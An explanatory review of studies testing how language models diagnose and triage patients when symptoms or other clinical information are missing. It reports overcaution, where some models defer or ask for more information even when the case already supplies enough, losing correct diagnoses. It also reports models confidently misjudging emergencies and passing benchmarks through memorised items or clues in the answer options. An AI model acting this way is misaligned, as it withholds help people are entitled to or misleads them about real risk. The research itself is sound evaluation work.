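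These scores are lower than guessing would produce. Each question had at most seven options, four or five original ones and up to two extra, so random answers would be right at least 14% of the time. GPT-4 therefore favored a particular wrong answer. It was probably the original diagnosis, but Yan and colleagues counted only whether the new answer was right, so their results can't confirm this.

GPT-4 can reasonably be defended, because removing a symptom usually makes a diagnosis less certain without ruling it out. Suppose the question about the man's headache no longer mentions the heater, and the options are carbon monoxide poisoning, meningitis, a brain tumour and a stroke. Carbon monoxide poisoning may still be the best of the four. The instruction to give the correct option also doesn't encourage the model to answer "none of the above."

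That defence doesn't work when the case contradicts the diagnosis. Yan and colleagues also reversed symptoms, for example by changing "with" to "without" so that a reported symptom became a denied one. The right answer changed in 2,921 of 3,463 questions (84%), compared with 31% when they only deleted a symptom. This fits the expectation that a denied symptom should be stronger evidence than an unmentioned one. GPT-4 answered only 90 of the 2,921 correctly (3.1%), so its answers seem to have depended little on symptoms, even when the text explicitly denied them.

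GPT-4 identified some impossible cases. One question describes a 14-year-old girl with irregular periods, and the right answer is normal development. When the researchers changed the girl to a boy, GPT-4 flagged the contradiction, while GPT-3.5 diagnosed polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder of women. GPT-4 correctly answered 345 (5.3%) of the 6,528 altered questions whose right answer had changed, and 121 of those 345 involved a change of sex like this one.

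A newer test, *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), lets models answer that they cannot determine the result. When the answer could not be determined without the missing information, almost all the models were less accurate than on complete cases, and their most common error was to assume a plausible value for what was missing. They also sometimes declined to answer when the remaining information was enough, so training a model to decline more often could replace one error with the other.

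### Why a score can rise after a deletion

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) tested language models on judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about medical notes. Scores held steady or improved in 151 of 270 comparisons after the text was damaged, and 38 of those were improvements. None of the tasks involved diagnosing a patient, so these results are not strong evidence that language models cope well with incomplete medical information.

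The study compared typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike, and redaction, which meant deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. Redaction did the most harm. In a summary of 24 comparisons for each kind of damage, redaction never improved a score and cut it by more than half in four comparisons. Neither typing errors nor sound-alike words ever cut a score by more than half. A model can often work out that "diabtes" means diabetes, but it can't recover a deleted word when nothing in the remaining text points to it.

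One of the improvements came from an abstract about gallbladder cancer. The answer key listed it as a digestive disease, but the model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour). When the researchers damaged words such as "cancer," the model switched to digestive disease and its score rose. Its first answer was arguably just as good, since gallbladder cancer is both.

Random redaction also differs from patients' own omissions because it leaves broken sentences, which show that something is missing. A woman who forgets to mention her flight still describes her calf in complete sentences.

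### Diagnosis from the history alone

Removing all the examination findings and test results from a case leaves a complete history, which is the most that many people at home could provide. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, this way on 30 of the 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues had used to test symptom checkers. ChatGPT's diagnosis was correct in 23 cases (76.7%, which the paper gives as 76.6%) when it had only the history, and in 28 (93.3%) when it had the full vignette.

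The history-only figure is close to the 76% to 82.5% that earlier studies found for physicians, but it comes from only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 59% and 88%. The vignettes had also been public since 2015, so they may have been in the model's training data.

Small grading decisions also affect measured accuracy. The physicians who compared the diagnoses accepted "acute sinusitis" for a patient with a viral infection of the nose and throat, but rejected "viral upper respiratory tract infection" for a patient with a sore throat.

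ChatGPT mistook appendicitis for gastroenteritis when the history didn't mention the pain moving, as it typically does in appendicitis. It missed an ear infection when the history mentioned cold symptoms but nothing about the ear. These errors are expected in theory, because the missing detail would have distinguished two similar illnesses.

In a third case, the history of a patient with meningitis mentioned only headache and fever. The researchers asked ChatGPT up to five times for the single most likely diagnosis, and when it never gave one, they counted this as a mismatch. They did the same for a patient with cellulitis, a skin infection. Not naming a single cause may well be the best response to a headache and fever, especially if the reply recommends urgent care. If we count both responses as correct, the score from the history alone rises from 23 to 25 out of 30.

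ChatGPT's 77% is far higher than Llama's 9% to 26% in the MedClarify experiment, partly because the models differed, the MedClarify cases were harder, and Llama received less history. Fukuzawa and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full history in a clinician's words, while Wong and colleagues gave Llama little more than a main complaint.

### Early lists and final answers

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by revealing cases in stages, using 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models first listed possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), then chose tests, and later gave a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. They often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. When they had all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90%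 of the time, according to *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study.

The apparent drop from 90% to 20% when information is missing partly reflects strict marking. A model passed a question only if its answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), which is a failure rate of 80%.

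The final diagnoses also look worse under strict marking. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) puts their failure rate below 40%, which allows far more failures than the press release implies. The figures presumably differ because partly correct answers were counted differently. In Rao and colleagues' statistical model of accuracy on each question, final diagnoses scored about 21 points higher than differentials, a much smaller gap than the headlines suggest.

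Even that gap doesn't measure the effect of missing information, because the task changed too. Listing every possible cause of a sore calf without error is harder than naming the actual cause after reading the scan. For a fair comparison, the models would have to give the most likely diagnosis at both stages.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a test of 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases, which scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning about alternatives. The models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis and 43.6% on alternatives, and all 32 did worst at considering alternatives. Because this 23-point gap appeared within the same cases, the difficulty of considering alternatives could explain most of what Rao and colleagues found.

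Some language models may settle too early on a single answer, as Rao and colleagues conclude, but the study's scoring can't establish this. It fails both a model that lists only a strain and one that lists a strain, a clot, an infection and one condition too many. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the newer models may have performed below their best.

### Better than physicians at triage

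The strongest evidence that language models can work with limited information comes from an American emergency department. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 real patients. The model and two attending physicians suggested diagnoses at several points in each patient's care, and other physicians rated the suggestions without knowing their source.

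At the first triage, when records had the least information, o1 identified the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases. The two physicians did so in 50.0% and 55.3%, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. That is 51 patients for the model, compared with 38 and 42 for the physicians. The model's lead was largest at this stage, though one would expect it to be smallest if language models were unusually bad at handling incomplete cases.

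This result is consistent with the large losses in the masking experiments. Those experiments compare a model with itself when it has more information, while Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with physicians who had the same information. A model can lose a lot of accuracy and still do better than a physician who loses more. The model in their study still missed the diagnosis in about a third of the patients at triage.

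The language model and the physicians both worked only from text, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study*. That puts the physicians at a disadvantage, since they normally see the patient and ask questions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions about a patient in real time.

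The main limitation for self-diagnosis is that clinicians wrote the notes. A triage note may be short, but a clinician has usually chosen the questions, translated the answers into medical terms and recorded signs such as the pulse. If the woman with the sore calf goes to hospital, a triage nurse might write that she has one swollen calf, a fast pulse and a recent long flight. At home she might type only that her leg hurts. Brodeur and colleagues show that o1 could do a lot with notes like the nurse's, but we can infer little from this about how it would do with the woman's own description.

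### Models from late 2026

Most tests of the newest models give them little information at first and require them to ask for the rest. These tests resemble removal tests, except that what stays missing depends on what the model asks.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) covers 31 models and 333 tasks. Each task has a diagnosis the model must reach, questions it must ask and tools it must use. A strict pass requires the model to meet all the criteria.

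| Model | Correct diagnosis | Essential questions asked | Required tools completed | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 70.6% | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all 31 models | 73.6% | – | 27.9% | 13.4% |

The two Opus models diagnosed about nine in ten patients correctly but scored below 50% on the required tools. Haiku, a smaller and older model, scored only 8% on the required tools but was right in 72% of tasks. In many of these tasks, the models probably reached the right diagnosis without some of the evidence that the benchmark required.

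This may be harmless. If a patient's answers already make a strained calf very likely, skipping an ultrasound scan may not change the first diagnosis. But doctors also order tests to rule out dangerous conditions that are unlikely, and, as with the sudden headache, a score for naming the most likely condition doesn't measure whether the dangerous ones were ruled out.

In the study of blood cancer cases, models that obtained a larger share of the available information were more accurate. The correlation was 0.69, which accounts for about 48% of the variation in accuracy between models. As with symptom checkers, though, the models that gathered more information may also be better in other ways.

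Language models often diagnose complete cases well but struggle when the evidence arrives bit by bit. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) attributes this to failures to identify critical evidence, use it, and update the diagnosis when it arrives. If so, giving a model the missing symptom later in a conversation may not fully undo the effect of leaving it out at the start.

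## Whether language models notice that information is missing

Even an ideal reader is less accurate when a symptom is missing, but a model that notices the gap should become less certain and either ask for more information or advise seeking care sooner. Several experiments from 2026 tested for these reactions, mostly in newer models than those used in the removal tests.

### A simulated headache clinic

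Auger and Scott (2026) invented 1,000 patients with headache or facial pain for *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They chose headache because doctors diagnose it almost entirely from what the patient reports. The patients were split roughly equally among 33 diagnoses. A program gave each patient the features that the international classification of headaches requires for their diagnosis and chose the other features at random.

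A small language model then played the patient and answered a scripted doctor's questions. The patients were terse or rambling, played down the pain or panicked, and their English ranged from broken to fluent. One said the pain felt "like a storm inside my skull" and went on to mention a stranger's sandwich.

The researchers controlled how much of each patient's history a transcript could include. A complete transcript could draw on 40 clinical features, while the sparsest included only 20% of them, or about eight. Patients couldn't volunteer the withheld facts. Each patient appeared at only one level of completeness, so the researchers compared different groups of patients rather than the same patient with and without a detail.

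GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini read every transcript. They listed the possible diagnoses, indicated whether the patient needed a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture, answered two questions about drugs, and chose how soon a clinician should see the patient. For the scans and the lumbar puncture, they could also answer that it was inappropriate to decide from the information given.

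| | GPT-5.2, complete history | GPT-5.2, 20% of features | GPT-5-mini, complete history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis somewhere on the list | 97.5% | 51% | 84.9% | 48% |
| Average number of conditions listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Declined to decide on a scan or puncture | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

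Much of the fall in accuracy was unavoidable, since nobody could use eight facts to tell 33 kinds of headache apart. The models' response to the missing information is more worrying. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by more than 45 percentage points, but the model declined to decide only 8.6 percentage points more often.

The constant length of the list is weaker evidence. The model may list five conditions by default, and a list of five can reflect great doubt if all five are about equally likely. Auger and Scott also asked for a percentage for each condition, which would have tested this directly, but their main results don't include the percentages.

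### Which headaches drop off the list

The average hides large differences between diagnoses. These are GPT-5.2's results for some of them:

| True diagnosis | On the list, complete history | On the list, 20% of features |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine, with or without aura | 100% | 100% |
| Tension-type headache | 100% | 100% |
| Brain tumour | 100% | 83% |
| Giant cell arteritis (inflamed arteries, which can cause blindness) | 100% | 83% |
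| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 100% | 50% |
| Meningitis | 100% | 50% |
| Acute angle-closure glaucoma (a sudden rise in eye pressure) | 100% | 50% |
| Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure around the brain) | 100% | 33% |
| Reversible cerebral vasoconstriction syndrome (narrowing of the brain's arteries) | 100% | 17% |

The 1,000 patients were spread over 33 diagnoses and five levels, so each percentage is based on about six patients. One more success in a group of six would raise 50% to 67%. The individual rows are therefore unreliable, but together they suggest that the model listed the right emergency for about 22 of 42 patients with sparse histories.

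Accuracy fell just as far for rare but harmless headaches. With sparse histories, GPT-5.2 never listed the correct diagnosis for patients with headaches brought on by sex. So the model doesn't seem to miss dangerous conditions in particular. It probably still lists the few conditions it would suggest for almost any headache. If so, its perfect score on migraine doesn't show that it recognised migraine from eight facts, because a program that put migraine on every list would score 100% even with a blank transcript. Testing this would require knowing how often GPT-5.2 listed migraine for patients who had something else.

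A small drop in overall accuracy can therefore hide a serious risk. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 people with headaches have migraine or a tension-type headache and 20 have one of the seven emergencies in the table. At GPT-5.2's rates, the list includes the correct diagnosis for all 1,000 people when their histories are complete and for about 990 when they are sparse. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, but the ten or so people whose diagnosis is missing from the list make up about half of those with an emergency.

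### Scans, punctures and urgency

Auger and Scott counted triage as unsafe when a model told someone with one of these emergencies to manage at home or to see a clinician in one to six months. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe triage to 3 of 43 patients with complete histories and 18 of 42 with sparse ones. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, though the true rate for sparse histories could be anywhere from about 29% to 57%.

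The paper's most alarming number is based on very few patients. According to the abstract, the models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures for subarachnoid haemorrhage when transcripts were incomplete. This figure covers patients whose bleed happened between 12 hours and 14 days earlier, when doctors typically recommend a puncture, and whose transcripts contained at most 40% of the features. Across all levels of completeness, GPT-5.2 advised against the puncture for 12.5% of patients in that time window and GPT-5-mini for 18.8%. Those percentages and their margins of error fit a group of 16 patients, so the 100% describes at most two patients for GPT-5.2 and three for GPT-5-mini.

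When the time the headache began was missing from the transcript, both models gave a definite yes or no about the puncture, although the right answer was that nobody could decide yet.

Some errors were unrelated to missing information. Neither model ever recommended a lumbar puncture for patients with signs of raised pressure around the brain, even when it had the complete history and the right diagnosis. GPT-5.2 also gave unsafe triage advice to 23.5% of the women with emergencies and 7.3% of the men, which Auger and Scott attribute to poor handling of uncertainty. However, the women may have had a different mix of emergencies from the men.

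### Was the advice wrong, given what the models knew?

A model that sends home a patient with a bleed may still have made a reasonable judgement from the eight facts it was given. Seven of the 33 diagnoses in this simulation were emergencies, so about one patient in five had one. That proportion was not available to the models, and it would be far smaller in an ordinary clinic. Every transcript also ended with a normal neurological examination, which makes several of these emergencies less likely.

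The patients' silence about how quickly the pain began was also misleading. The doctor first asked them to describe the headache in their own words, and a real person whose pain had become severe within seconds might well have mentioned it then. These patients couldn't if the program had withheld that fact. By the formula given earlier, their silence therefore had no value as evidence, but a reader of the transcript would reasonably have found it mildly reassuring.

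These points weaken the result but don't excuse it. If a sparse history leaves even a 2% chance of an emergency, an urgent appointment is worthwhile if missing the emergency is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Most people would probably agree that missing meningitis is worse than that.

Auger and Scott's triage results can't show whether the models underestimated the risk of an emergency or gave too little weight to missing one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. The researchers ask a model for the probability of an emergency, ask separately for its triage advice, and work out which weighting of missed emergencies against needless referrals best explains its choices. A model that recommends emergency care only when it estimates the risk at above 10% is acting as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as a needless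 referral.

The form of the questions also matters. The models couldn't ask the patient anything, and the triage question had four options, none of which was "I need to know more." Free text allows a better reply because a model can explain how its advice depends on the missing information instead of choosing a single letter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) gives the example of a model that told someone with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to hospital at once if the reading was above 180/120, to a clinic within a day if it was between 140 and 180, and within two weeks if it was lower.

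But such replies can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When the researchers let AI judges label these replies "deferred" instead of making them assign each one to one of the four categories, one model's accuracy fell from 71.7% to about 66%, because the judges had been counting some replies as correct even though the model had not committed to an answer.

### The missing comparison with clinicians

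Auger and Scott write that clinicians become more cautious when a history is sparse. But no clinician read their transcripts, and the studies of doctors' confidence described earlier give reason to doubt that clinicians always do this.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, compared six models with three emergency clinicians on triage. They revealed conversations between a nurse and a patient one piece at a time. After each piece, the models and clinicians could either rate the urgency from 1 to 5 or wait for more. Most of the models gave a rating after a quarter or half of the conversation that followed the main complaint, while the clinicians tended to wait longer.

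The clinicians were also far more accurate than the models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct urgency and 0 is no better than chance, they scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on 50 conversations. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma, scored 0.30, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22. The models judged urgency much better from complete written records, scoring 0.59 to 0.70.

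Srirag and colleagues also deleted parts of the conversations. Deleting the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' performance at every later stop. Deleting later exchanges changed almost nothing because the models had hardly used that information. Two of the models could pick out red flags from the later exchanges when asked, so they hadn't simply failed to understand the text.

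The gap may be smaller in real use. Language models wrote the 50 conversations from real hospital records, and the clinicians scored surprisingly high for a task on which real triage nurses make mistakes, so the conversations may have contained unusually clear clues. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the comparison with clinicians, although turning it on didn't help most of the models when they had to rate urgency at every stop.

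### When a message stops halfway

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested free-text replies, so the models could ask for any information. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing models. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing.

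Other language models marked the replies, and the results depended on which ones:

| Model | Overconfident replies, judged by GPT-5.5 | Overconfident replies, judged by three models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it marked its own replies and third when others marked them. It judged every model leniently, but was somewhat more lenient towards itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash came last, but it is a smaller, cheaper model than the other three, so its rank isn't a fair measure of Google's best model.

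Two independent clinicians then marked 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One accepted 52% and judged the rest overconfident, the other accepted 70%, and the AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the replies that all four AI judges had accepted.

The two clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50 replies, but this doesn't necessarily mean either was careless. A doctor who wants a model to ask questions before it advises will reject a reply that another doctor accepts because it gives sensible advice for each possibility. A failure rate doesn't mean very much until someone chooses which standard to apply.

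The deletions also did not always remove information needed for an answer. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened messages behind the 50 replies and judged that only 19 were underdetermined and the other 14 were still answerable. Some of the 33 were requests to rewrite text or do paperwork, for which medical caution makes little sense. The three replies by Claude Opus 4.8 that GPT-5.5 marked as failures were a one-word rewrite, a correction of someone's English and an empty response, rather than confident diagnoses.

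The order of the models holds up fairly well despite this problem. Under a slightly stricter counting rule, Claude Opus 4.8 overcommitted in 7% of its replies to messages that were both clinical and underdetermined, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 each in 21%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 32%. Afrasyab did the checking, and his company paid for the study, but the two clinicians had no stake in it.

Of the 33 messages, 24 broke off mid-word. One read, "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini noticed that the question had been cut off, guessed the rest and answered firmly anyway. Models presumably notice a broken word more often than a symptom missing from complete sentences, but this test included too few messages that ended cleanly to tell.

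### Removing the answer is not removing the evidence

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models how confident they were, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The newest model was GPT-5.

In the first experiment, the researchers added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, but didn't remove any information. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, while its average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. Because the warnings were false alarms, GPT-5 was right to stay about as confident as it was accurate, though the researchers describe the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Some other models were badly calibrated to begin with. For example,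 Mistral 7B, a small open model, was right half the time but reported 99% confidence.

In the second experiment, the researchers deleted the correct option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer."

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
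| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 chose the new option least often of the three models, but its confidence fell by about 12 points and it made far fewer high-confidence errors. It would therefore rank last if judged only on how often it abstained, but first if judged only on confident errors.

Either measure shows little about incomplete histories, because the questions still included all the patient's information. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and offers vitamins A, D and K and "insufficient information." The question gives enough information to answer vitamin C, but that isn't on the list, so all four options are wrong. By contrast, when a woman doesn't mention her flight, all the diagnoses are still available, but the evidence for choosing between them is missing.

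Afrasyab tested both kinds of removal on newer models. In 200 questions from the same exam collection, he replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the other answers was correct, and the models chose it about 60% to 75% of the time. But this statement was true, and he mentioned in his instructions that such an option might be correct, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

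He also deleted the whole patient case from 100 US licensing exam questions, leaving only the final question and the options. This is much closer to removing a history. The models picked a specific answer 10% to 20% of the time instead of saying that they lacked information. Claude Opus 4.8 picked one most often, though it had been the most careful model in the free-text conversations. A model that is careful in one format may therefore not be careful in another.

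### Judging whether the facts are enough

A missing fact matters only if it could change the conclusion. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an exact test using 15 clinical scores. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

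For an incomplete case, one works out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow. The case is settled if

lowest possible total ≥ threshold, or highest possible total < threshold

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the case is settled even though three items are missing. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes, and an unknown stroke history could have one point or three, so this patient still needs a question even though only one item is missing.

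The researchers showed models two incomplete cases at a time and asked which one was settled. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 34% of pairs without extended reasoning and 2% with the maximum amount. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 43% to 13%.

Then they added one relevant fact to the unsettled case, chosen so that the case stayed unsettled. Most models became more likely to call it settled, even with reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 13% to 23%, and GPT-5.5's from 2% to 5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding irrelevant text to the unsettled case had no such effect on these two models. A chatbot could therefore treat a long, medically detailed message as complete even when it lacks the fact that would settle the case.

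GPT-5.5's 2% is impressive, but the task was easier than finding gaps in a patient's message. The prompt named the scoring system and what the model had to decide, so the missing information was easy to spot.

### Decide, ask or defer

When a model detects that information is missing, it can ask the patient for it or hand the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested models on 50 synthetic cases, showing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence in each, for a total of 200 situations. The models weren't told how much evidence was hidden. They could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

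| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. They disagreed in 37 of the 50 cases even when given all the evidence. Whether a person gets a diagnosis, a question or a referral may depend heavily on which chatbot they use. Some of the difference could come from the settings, since the researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra but left the other two models on their defaults.

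Qwen often asked for more information, but not only when it needed it. It asked in half of the cases in which it already had everything. When it asked with evidence still hidden, it could choose which fact to see, and Yang and Wu compared its choices with facts picked at random. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis more often after its own choice (68% against 57%), but its diagnoses were right about equally often either way (65% against 67%).

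The researchers also ran Qwen with only two choices, to decide or to abstain. It made 137 diagnoses, of which 105 were right and 32 wrong. Adding the options to ask and defer prevented or corrected 14 of the 32 errors, but Qwen no longer gave the right diagnosis in 43 of the 105 situations. It also made new errors in other situations, so wrong diagnoses fell only from 16% to 15% of all situations, while correct ones fell from 52.5% to 39%.

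Not all of those 43 are real losses. If Qwen had guessed correctly from a quarter of the evidence, asking for more was arguably better. The cases specify only the correct diagnosis, not the correct action, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 43 were excessive caution.

### The argument about reasoning from silence

Sivanathan and colleagues think the problem comes from how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict the most probable continuation of a text, then to produce replies that people like. It doesn't learn in either stage that missing a bleed is far worse than ordering a needless scan, or that the decisive fact may be one the patient never mentioned. They conclude that more medical knowledge won't solve the problem, and that larger models won't solve it on their own.

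They also argue that the reassuring studies left out the patients who would have exposed the problem. In one clinic trial of a diagnostic chatbot, staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. In a study of an automated primary care service, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases where the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the cases it screened out.

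Eight of the paper's 13 authors list an affiliation with a company, Atman Labs, and the paper declares no conflict of interest. It doesn't explain what Atman Labs does, so readers can't judge whether the company stands to gain from the argument. The paper is about AI that triages patients with little or no clinician involvement, a narrower subject than its title might suggest.

The criticism of the earlier studies is strong, and readers can check it without accepting the theory about training. The evidence that models ignore what patients leave out is weaker, because much of it comes from Auger and Scott's simulation. In the story of the woman with the suitcase, the tool also advises against a lumbar puncture. Auger and Scott found this error in very few patients with a known time of onset.

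The weakest part is the theory that developers' training methods stop models from noticing missing information. If that were true, one wouldn't expect Claude Opus 4.8 to overcommit in 8% of shortened conversations and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%, or extra reasoning to cut GPT-5.5's errors from 34% to 2%. These results suggest that companies can train or configure models to do much better.

The better results don't establish that newer models have overcome the problem, because they come from messages with visible breaks and from scores with a known list of items. GPT-5.5 was also tested in the triage conversations and did badly. No one has yet tested the late-2026 models in the headache simulation, which would be a more direct check.

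More deferral isn't always an improvement. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, found that models that deferred more often when information was insufficient generally also deferred more often when it was sufficient. Such models may be more reluctant to answer without being better at spotting gaps. Sivanathan and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary referrals also crowd emergency departments and lead to needless tests.

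Abstaining can do harm even when a clinician is there to take over. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was clearly wrong. A person at home could easily read a model's "I can't tell from this" the same way.

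## Why a model can be right without the information it needs

An exam question describes a woman with a throbbing headache on one side, zigzag lines in her vision beforehand, and pain from bright light. A chatbot answers "migraine," which is correct. A researcher then deletes the sentence about bright light, and the chatbot still answers "migraine." There are at least five possible explanations:

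- The deleted detail was redundant, because the zigzag lines and the throbbing already pointed to migraine.
- The model fell back on the commonest diagnosis, and would say "migraine" for almost any headache.
- The model recognised a published exam question from the sentences that remained.
- The answer options, or the habits of people who write exam questions, gave the answer away.
- The model gives no weight to details of this kind, and would have said "migraine" even if the woman had denied that light hurt her eyes.

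Of these explanations, only redundancy is reassuring, because under the others the answer could easily have stayed the same even if the deleted detail had been the one that mattered.

### Ninety migraines and ten haemorrhages

Suppose that 100 people have headaches, 90 from migraine and 10 from a subarachnoid haemorrhage. (The real share of haemorrhages is far lower.) A program that always answers "migraine" is right 90% of the time but misses every haemorrhage. Its answer is also perfectly stable, because deleting details from a patient's history never changes it.

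By comparison, a program could answer "haemorrhage" if the pain began suddenly and "migraine" otherwise. If 90% of haemorrhages and 10% of other headaches begin suddenly, as in the earlier example, the program would answer "haemorrhage" for nine people with haemorrhages and nine with migraines.

| | Always answers "migraine" | Uses the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with full histories | 90 | 90 |
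| Haemorrhages missed | 10 | 1 |
| Migraines called haemorrhages | 0 | 9 |
| Answers unchanged after deleting the onset | 100 | 82 |
| Correct answers that stay correct after deleting the onset | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |

The two programs are equally accurate, but the one that always answers "migraine", and so misses every haemorrhage, does better on a removal test. EvalPrompt would have scored it at 100%. If a missed haemorrhage is as bad as 250 unneeded scans, this program does as much harm as 2,500 unneeded scans, while the program that uses the onset does as much as 259.

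When the onset is missing, both programs answer "migraine" for all 100 people and are right for 90. Migraine is the most likely cause, but a 10% chance of a haemorrhage still calls for a question or a scan.

Reporting accuracy separately for each diagnosis would expose a program that always answers "migraine", because it would score 100% on migraines and 0% on haemorrhages. A model that had memorised the cases could still score 100% on both and go undetected.

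### Correct answers without the picture

Researchers can easily test whether a model needs a medical image to answer a question by removing the image and keeping the text. One group did this in stress tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models that newer ones have since replaced. On 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its score fell further, from 80.9% to 67.6%.

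The small loss on the *JAMA* questions may be harmless. Clinicians who rated the questions judged that most could be answered from the text alone, without the pictures.

That explanation doesn't work for the next test, which used only *New England Journal* questions that the researchers had judged impossible to answer without the picture. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy without the picture |
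|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored so low without the picture because it often refused to choose an answer. Refusing was the best response to a question that nobody could answer, but it counts as a failure when the score is based only on correct answers.

The wrong options seem to have helped the other models. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with another plausible one, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell from 37.7% to 33.1%. It kept falling as they replaced more, and reached 20.0%, the same as guessing, once all four were new. A model that had only memorized the right answer should still have found it among the new options. GPT-5 may have used clues in how the original options related to one another, or memorized them as a set. When GPT-5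 had the picture, the replacements raised its accuracy to 90.9%, probably because the new options were easier to rule out with the picture.

In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown," which was arguably the best answer available without the picture. But GPT-5 chose the original answer in 42.9% of cases, slightly more often than before, so it seems to have often treated "unknown" as one more option to eliminate.

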